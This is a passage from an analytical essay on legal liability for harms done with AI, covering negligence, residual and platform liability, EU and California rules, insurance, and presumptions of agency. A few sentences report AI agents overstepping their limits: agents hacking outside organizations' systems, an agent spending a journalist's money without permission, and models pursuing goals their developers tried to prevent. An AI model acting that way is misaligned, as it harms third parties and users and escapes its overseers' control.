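But design liability doesn't require a tool that nobody can abuse. A kitchen knife isn't defective, because no alternative design would cut meat but not people. A victim must identify a precaution that would have worked at a reasonable cost, or she loses. The objection would be sound against a rule that made developers pay for all misuse, but it doesn't defeat the tenants' claim, because they can identify a $200,000 filter.

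Hindsight is a more serious problem. After an accident, the weakness that caused it stands out, and fixing it looks cheap. But suppose the testers had found a thousand equally worrying weaknesses, with the 5% chance of harm spread evenly among them. Each $200,000 filter would then have prevented only $900 of expected loss, and fixing all thousand would have cost $200 million. A jury sees the injured tenants and the one missing filter, but not the other weaknesses or the honest engineers whose work a stricter model would have refused, so it could easily call the developer careless when it wasn't.

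Judges can require evidence about all the known weaknesses and how the fix would have burdened other users. Legislatures could also settle some of these questions beforehand, with statutes that divide duties by role. Neither measure would remove the risk of mistakes, but developers should find it easier to defend a decision if they recorded their reasons at the time.

A developer can sometimes also take a precaution that barely inconveniences honest customers. In the bank fraud, it could have paused any account that sent thousands of messages in a bank's name until the customer proved a connection to that bank, which a real bank could do in a few minutes. The developer's best defence for omitting this check would be that the victims' losses were purely financial, not that general-purpose tools are difficult to design.

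## Rules proposed for dividing responsibility

The boiler developer was careless because it left out a filter that would have prevented far more harm than it cost. But a company may have little reason to buy such a filter if the law makes only the wrongdoer pay and the wrongdoer has no money. Many of the rules proposed for AI companies are meant to solve that problem without making useful products too risky to sell.

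### A wrongdoer who cannot pay

Suppose a customer's use of a model has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm to strangers. The developer could take a precaution that costs $1 million and cuts the chance to 2%. This would reduce the expected harm from $5 million to $1 million, a saving of $4 million, so the precaution is clearly worthwhile.

If the customer could pay for all the harm he did, making him alone liable would be enough. The safer model would cut his expected liability by $4 million, so he would pay the developer an extra $1 million for it. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, prove this for a competitive market in which buyers can see how safe a product is.

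Now suppose the customer has only $2 million. His expected liability is $200,000 without the precaution and $40,000 with it, so the precaution is worth $160,000 to him. He won't pay $1 million for it, and a developer that owes the victims nothing won't take it for their sake. Because the customer bears only 4% of the harm, he values the precaution at 4% of what it is worth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which companies that deploy AI check its work too little because they bear only a fraction of the harm it does.

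The result changes if the developer must pay whatever the customer can't, which here is $48 million. The precaution then cuts the developer's expected liability from $4.8 million to $960,000. The developer takes the precaution because it saves $3.84 million and costs $1 million. Hay and Spier call this rule residual-manufacturer liability. They show that when users are alike and can't pay in full, it is the best of the rules that ignore how careful anyone was. The customer still pays first, so he also has some reason to be careful.

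A related argument would place liability on the cheapest avoider, the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this idea to AI, following the economist Steven Shavell, but adds that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that faces no liability will do too little to prevent it. In the bank fraud, the developer could have paused the suspicious account, and the victims' banks could perhaps have delayed large transfers to new recipients.

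American courts sometimes reason this way. In 2021 a California court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective hoverboard, even though an overseas seller had shipped it directly to the customer. The court thought Amazon was "well situated to take cost-effective measures" (Hua and Spier, *Holding Platforms Liable*, 2024).

On its own, the cheapest-avoider argument puts no obvious limit on who can be held responsible. Hay and Spier give the example of Timothy McVeigh, who made the Oklahoma City bomb from fertilizer and diesel fuel and carried it in a rented truck. They ask whether the fertilizer manufacturer, the fuel company and the truck company should all pay for the 168 deaths, and leave the question open. If someone can prevent harm cheaply, that is a good reason to impose a duty on them, but a court still has to decide what the duty requires.

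### A useful product withdrawn

The rule that gives the developer a reason to be careful can also lead it to stop offering a useful service. Suppose the risky use is a free service that helps volunteers translate health warnings, with the same risk and precaution as before. The service is worth $6 million to the public, but the developer earns only $500,000 of that, from a sponsor.

With the precaution, the service would cost society $1 million for the precaution itself and $1 million in remaining expected harm. The public would still have a net gain of $4 million. But the developer would pay for the precaution and expect to pay victims another $960,000. It would lose $1.46 million, so it would withdraw the service.

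| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's expected result | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user is liable | Offers the service without the precaution | $0.5 million gain | $1 million |
| The developer pays the remainder | Withdraws the service | Zero | Zero |
| The developer pays the remainder but receives a $1.5 million subsidy | Offers the service with the precaution | $0.04 million gain | $4 million |

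In this case, even user-only liability, though flawed, works better than residual liability. Most of the people who benefit are not the developer's customers, so it cannot charge them by raising its price.

A cap on liability sometimes helps. If the service earned $1.5 million, paying the whole remainder would still drive the developer out, but a $15 million cap would not. The precaution would cut the developer's expected liability from $1.5 million to $300,000, so it would be worth taking, and the total cost of $1.3 million would leave a small profit. A cap at any level would fail to make the developer offer the original service with the precaution, because the precaution alone costs twice what that service earns. A $4 million cap would keep the original service running without the precaution, since the developer would expect to pay victims only $400,000. A legislature would also need to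 know these figures in advance to set the right cap, and it rarely would.

Manufacturer liability can also drive away harmless customers. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make. Of every hundred buyers, 99 value it at $12.99 and do no harm, while one values it at $310.01 and does $300 of harm. If only users are liable and none can pay, the product sells for $10 and everyone buys it. If the manufacturer is liable, it must add the average harm of $3 to the price. At $13 the harmless buyers leave, and the price rises to $310 because only the harmful buyer remains. He does as much harm as before, though his victims are now compensated, and the other 99 go without a product they wanted.

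The same could happen with AI, since a fraudster who expects to steal $2 million will pay more than a student will. But Hay and Spier's example assumes that the seller can't tell its buyers apart. A developer that checks identities and watches for suspicious use can refuse to serve the fraudster instead of charging the student more to cover the cost of the fraud.

### What the models find about platforms and AI companies

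Hua and Spier model that possibility with a platform that charges sellers for access to users and can spend money on finding and blocking harmful sellers. If the sellers can pay for the harm they do, the platform doesn't need to be liable. If they can't, liability leads the platform either to raise its price enough to deter harmful sellers or to look for them. The best level of liability may be less than the full amount that the sellers can't pay.

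A hypothetical example shows why. A harmful seller earns $58 from each dealing with a user, and each dealing has an 80% chance of doing $100 of harm. Each one therefore costs society $22 on average, the $80 of expected harm minus the seller's $58 gain. An honest seller earns $30 per dealing, with a 10% chance of the same harm. None of the sellers can pay damages, and the platform charges them all $30 per dealing, the most that honest sellers will pay.

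A platform with no liability earns $30 from each harmful dealing, so it has no reason to stop them. With full liability, it expects to lose $50 per harmful dealing, so it spends too much on searching. If it owes $65 each time a user suffers the $100 harm, it expects to lose $22 per harmful dealing. Society loses the same amount, so the platform spends the right amount on searching.

This calculation counts the harmful seller's $58 as a benefit to society. That may be reasonable for a careless seller of cheap goods, but not for a thief. If the thief's gain doesn't count, each harmful transaction costs everyone else $50, because the victims lose $80 and the platform receives $30, so full liability is correct. Hua and Spier's reason for reducing a platform's liability therefore doesn't apply to fraud. A better reason is that the platform might block honest sellers by mistake, which their basic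 model leaves out.

They also find that platform liability is unnecessary if users can see how carefully the platform checks its sellers, bear all the harm themselves, and can refuse to deal. The bank's customers had no say in the fraudster's access to the model.

Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, finds that platform liability can help or hurt consumers, and that it is less likely to help when sellers are judgment-proof (can't be made to pay damages). But if the platform can screen out such sellers, liability encourages it to do so and the gains are larger. An AI developer can screen its customers in this way if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights.

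Other models address whether the developer or the user should pay when AI makes a mistake. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) consider an expert, such as a doctor, who may rely on an AI's false answer and harm a patient. Making the doctor liable gives her the right incentive to check the answer, while making the developer liable gives it a reason to improve accuracy, which she can't observe when she buys the system. They conclude that the doctor should be liable only if her checking is critical and liability will make her check, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary.

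In their model, a more accurate system can lead doctors to stop checking its answers while checking is still worthwhile. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves, so a legislature would be wise to schedule a review. The argument for relying on users to supervise AI is much weaker when the user is the danger, because a doctor wants a correct answer but a fraudster won't check his messages for honesty.

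*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, and the developer gains from safety only through the fees they pay. It may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of a safer model. Minimum safety standards increase investment, but strict ones reduce profits and could make the developer leave the market. Making the developer liable instead produces similar results. This is plausible because the two sides bargain over the fee, so the developer can pass the cost of liability on to its customers. The model concerns relatively minor errors by businesses that pay for their accidents, so it would be a poor guide to cases where customers disappear instead of paying.

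### Duties by role in the EU

The EU's AI Act instead assigns duties before anyone gets hurt. Its heaviest duties fall on the provider of a "high-risk" system, one used in a sensitive area such as education or justice, or as a safety component of certain products. Article 25 sets out who counts as the provider when several companies have worked on a system. A company takes over the role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

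If the licensed start-up turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking university applicants, it becomes the provider. Under an amendment the EU adopted in June 2026, the chatbot's original provider must help the start-up comply. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, that help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

The original provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A company could easily evade the duty by putting that sentence in its terms, continuing to sell to start-ups that plainly intend such uses, and leaving them to discover the system's weaknesses. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on whether a general-purpose system is itself high-risk, a disclaimer doesn't settle the question if the provider's other materials indicate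 that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. It would be sensible to apply the same test to the duty to help.

Regulators enforce these duties with fines, and they have to prove that a provider broke its duty but not that anyone suffered harm. The Act itself doesn't entitle victims to damages, although a breach may help them prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive. *Regulating AI Agents* objects that a developer can't foresee every risk that appears once someone connects its model to other tools, so a duty to share information won't fill all the gaps. The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

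Article 25 is useful for honest companies that would otherwise each assume another had done the safety work. It would do little about the bank fraud, because sending fake bank messages isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses, and the fraudster wouldn't have complied even if it were.

### Excuses and shares of blame

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, if a company's AI agent deletes a customer's records while tidying a database, the company can't defend itself by saying that nobody told the agent to delete them.

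AB 316 creates no new claim. The victim must still prove everything she had to prove before, and whoever was at fault pays. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was more to blame. A developer accused over a proxy's conduct will usually say that the customer did it, and AB 316 still allows that argument. Developers may object that an AI's unpredictability sometimes really does explain what happened, but they can present it as evidence that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

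Telling jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault may not shift the blame to the company that deployed it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. In one case, scammers faked a kidnapping call using a voice cloned from the victim's own videos. About 36% of the participants assigned some fault to the AI itself. When they learned that an AI can't legally be at fault, they had to divide the blame again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. In 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on the measure used, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. The participants answered online without deliberating, so the percentages may not carry over to real trials. The results still suggest that judges should explain what a company could have done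 differently, as well as tell jurors not to assign fault to the AI.

Some members of the US Congress want to make developers more directly liable. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make them responsible for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It might cover cases like one that Nguyen and colleagues mention, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organizations' systems in 2026. If a user asked an agent to collect prices and it broke into a competitor's computers, the competitor would have a claim against the developer without showing that the user was the developer's proxy.

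Much would depend on whose intention the word "unintended" refers to. The model in the bank fraud did what the customer intended, but not what the developer intended. If the customer's intention counts, the draft would not cover most deliberate misuse, and a developer could avoid liability by arguing that the customer had wanted the result. If the developer's intention counts, the draft could make the developer pay for nearly every crime committed with its model. Developers would object strongly, and the withdrawn translation service shows that their objection would have some merit. A legislature could limit the liability to actions that reasonable safeguards would have prevented, but victims would then again have to prove carelessness.

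A court dividing blame among several parties needs to know what each contributed. Mukherjee and Chang propose drawing a diagram with lines showing how people, organizations and AI systems affected one another. The court would examine the goal each AI system pursued, the harm it could predict and the safeguards it had, as evidence of the intent, foresight and care of the people behind it.

In the bank fraud, the map would connect the developer to its model, the model to the software firm's messaging tool, and the tool to the fraudster and his victims. The developer's records might show that its software had flagged the messages but that nobody had set it up to stop them. Those records would be valuable evidence, but the map can't be used to calculate each party's percentage of responsibility. A system's goal is also weak evidence of what its developer wanted, since models sometimes pursue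 goals their developers tried to prevent. A company could defeat the method by keeping few records, unless courts held missing records against it.

Even an accurate division of blame may leave victims with little if only the developer can pay. In the boiler case, some states would limit the tenants to the developer's 20% share. Others would let them collect the whole loss from the developer under a rule called joint and several liability. Some states apply that rule only to a defendant with most of the fault, which wouldn't help the tenants.

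Under Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, courts divide fault between developers and deployers when a system contributes to illegal discrimination. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care could instead owe the victim the full loss. Someone has to bear any share the wrongdoer doesn't pay. Companies would object that someone 20% at fault shouldn't pay 100% of the loss, but a careless company has a weaker claim to avoid the unpaid share than a victim who did nothing wrong.

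### Shields for companies and users

Other proposals would reduce liability. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes one, the "carrot", in which a company receives immunity if it accepts outside audits and discloses what it does. The hope is that companies will be more open about risks if being open can't lose them a lawsuit.

Suppose an audit in the $50 million example requires the developer to take the $1 million precaution. The developer gains by agreeing, because it avoids the $960,000 in expected liability it would otherwise face even after taking the precaution. Society gets the safer model, but people who are still harmed can recover only the customer's $2 million. If the auditor misses the problem, the developer skips the precaution and keeps its immunity, and strangers face a 10% chance of the same loss.

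The company could abuse this arrangement by choosing a lenient auditor and doing only what the checklist requires. Election law's firewall policies show how easily a written procedure can replace the conduct it is supposed to ensure. Victims would be right to object to complete immunity. A better rule would protect an audited company from punitive damages but still make it compensate people for their losses. The company should lose this protection if it hid something from the auditor.

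Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, would protect end users instead. They would not be liable for using AI negligently, but would remain liable for intentionally or recklessly using it to do wrong. In Pearson's example, an elderly blogger unknowingly publishes a scandal that an AI invented. The person defamed would have to prove more than carelessness to recover damages from him. Pearson expects this protection to encourage companies to filter out negligent uses, but that will happen only if victims can make the companies pay instead.

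The shield makes sense for people who can't reasonably be expected to understand what they are using. It makes much less sense for Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in Pearson's opening example, who gave a court a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Checking citations was his job, and De Chiara and colleagues' model shows why removing liability from such an expert can make matters worse. Businesses would also try to pass as ordinary end users. The shield doesn't protect the fraudster, because he acted intentionally, so it wouldn't make him a safer proxy.

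### Losses too large for one company

Residual liability depends on the developer being able to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that even large companies can be judgment-proof, and that such companies won't choose to buy insurance against liabilities they could never pay. Insurance would therefore have to be compulsory to solve the problem. Insurers might then charge careful developers less, provided they could tell which developers were careful, which is difficult when the risk is a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

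Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests making the leading AI companies insure one another. If one caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would cover the rest. Suppose the damage came to $100 billion and the company responsible could pay only $40 billion. Three competitors with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would split the remaining $60 billion, owing $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion. American states use a similar system to protect policyholders when an insurance company fails.

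Under Friedman's proposal, competitors would pay for harm a company was liable for, but only after the company had exhausted its own money. Victims would have to prove only that the company was liable. Friedman hopes that companies would watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards, since each would suffer from the others' mistakes. Making the company pay first is his main answer to the objection that it might take more risks if its competitors would pay. He recognizes that this could destroy a company whose safety work everyone needed, so he also considers having competitors pay earlier, with their payments treated as loans.

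The formula for the shares is a bigger problem. Friedman wants riskier companies to pay more, and suggests estimating risk from computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure how big a company is. Two companies of the same size would pay the same even if one tested its models thoroughly and the other barely tested them. The formula would need to include safety practices and past incidents, which are harder to measure and easier to dispute. Careful companies will object to paying for reckless ones, and it may not be possible to make foreign developers pay. Safety agreements among competitors could also be used to keep new companies out, which is a reason to be cautious about the antitrust exemption Friedman proposes.

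A no-fault fund, which Haykel calls a "net", would pay victims without deciding who was to blame. The United States already runs one for people injured by vaccines, financed by a tax on each dose. An AI fund could collect a levy from developers, and victims would have to prove only that AI had caused their loss. Such a fund would suit harms too small to sue over. Haykel recalls, for example, that OpenAI's agent Operator once spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission.

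A fund does little to prevent harm if every company pays at the same rate. Suppose a developer has 10% of the market and pays 10% of the levy. A $1 million precaution that reduced the fund's expected payments by $4 million would reduce the developer's own levy by only $400,000, so it wouldn't take the precaution. The levy would have to be higher for companies whose models did more harm, which would bring back some of the arguments about blame that the fund was meant to avoid. Fraud would also be hard for a fund to cover, because victims often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote the message that deceived them, and people could invent claims.

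### Rules aimed at proxies

None of these proposals does much to establish who an outsider is or whom it works for. A customer identification rule would help establish who it is by requiring developers to verify who is behind an account before giving it extensive access, much as banks must before opening an account. Developers would pay for the checks and probably pass on the cost. To enforce the rule, a regulator would only have to prove that a developer had skipped a check. Victims seeking damages would also have to show that the check would have stopped the wrongdoer. A completed check might still help victims find a wrongdoer it failed to stop.

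Criminals will get around identity checks by using stolen identities or buying access from resellers that don't check. Making the duty to check non-delegable would deal with careless resellers, because the developer would remain responsible for their checks. People with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents and abuse victims, would object, as would small developers that can't afford a verification department. Requiring checks only for dangerous capabilities or large volumes, such as ten thousand messages a day, would address much of this, since someone asking for help with a letter could stay anonymous. The rule wouldn't apply to people who download model weights anonymously unless it also covered the websites that distribute them.

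A rule could require any group that campaigns on AI laws to name its large donors and every firm it pays, which would help show whom the group works for. The rule would have to cover subcontractors too, because a group could otherwise list one consulting firm and hide everyone that firm hired. A group would owe a penalty for leaving something out, but nobody would owe damages for what the disclosure revealed. If such a rule had covered Leading the Future, the public would know which vendor had used Acutus.

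Donors on both sides of the AI debate may say that publicity exposes them to harassment. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, so a broad disclosure law would face a serious challenge. A narrower one could require the groups to keep full records and give them to an investigator who had evidence of deception. That would protect most donors' privacy, but someone outside the group would first have to discover the deception.

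A developer might also require the commissioned reseller to repay any damages that result from its sales, under an indemnity clause like the one xAI is using against Terry Harwood. The clause would not change what victims must prove, and the developer could recover only as much as the other party can pay. In the $50 million example, a developer indemnified by a customer with $2 million would still bear $48 million.

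A developer can also indemnify its customers. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over what its AI generates. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit a developer to making a better product, because it will pay if the product fails. A legislature could encourage these promises by making clauses unenforceable if they require customers to pay for a developer's own carelessness. It could also require resellers and licensed start-ups to carry insurance, though small businesses would complain about the premiums. Insurance would help when a reseller is negligent but not when it commits fraud, because insurers generally won't cover deliberate crimes.

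The most direct way to deal with proxies would be a presumption of agency that the company could rebut. Victims usually can't see the contracts and messages that show who controlled whom, while the company can. Under one version, a court would treat an outsider as the company's agent if the victim proved three things:

1. The outsider was doing work that the company had commissioned or paid for.
2. The company had the power to set the methods, targets or message of that work.
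3. The harm arose from that work.

The company could then rebut the presumption by producing its contracts, instructions and payment records to show that it had no real control or that the act was outside the task. If it didn't, it would owe the victims whatever its agent owed them.

The commissioned reseller that makes a million illegal sales calls would meet all three conditions. The paying customer wouldn't, because he is doing his own work, and neither would the anonymous downloader. The licensed start-up would usually fall outside the presumption too, unless the developer had hired it to build a product the developer was unwilling to sell under its own name.

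The presumption is harder to apply to the funded political group. If the group's vendor invents a reporter to deceive people, the presumption could apply between the group and the vendor, since the group hired the vendor and could tell it what to do. The group would then have to produce the instructions it gave. Holding the company behind the donors responsible would require proof that it had the same power over the group. Executives' donations would not be enough, because donating to a cause doesn't give the donor power over its methods. The presumption should cover only acts that are wrong in themselves, such as fraud or defamation. Otherwise it would discourage people from paying for lawful political speech.

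A victim would have to prove payment, power and a connection to the harm before the presumption applied. A rumour or a shared interest would not be enough, so companies could not fairly object that they had to prove a negative. They would be explaining a relationship that they chose to enter and could have documented. Small companies with poor records would have the most trouble, so a court should accept ordinary emails and invoices as evidence.

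A company that wanted to avoid the presumption could pay through two or three intermediaries, or give its instructions by telephone. Courts could reduce the problem of intermediaries by tracing payments and instructions through firms that merely passed them on. Telephone instructions are harder to trace, but an outsider facing a large judgment often has good reason to testify about who gave it the job.
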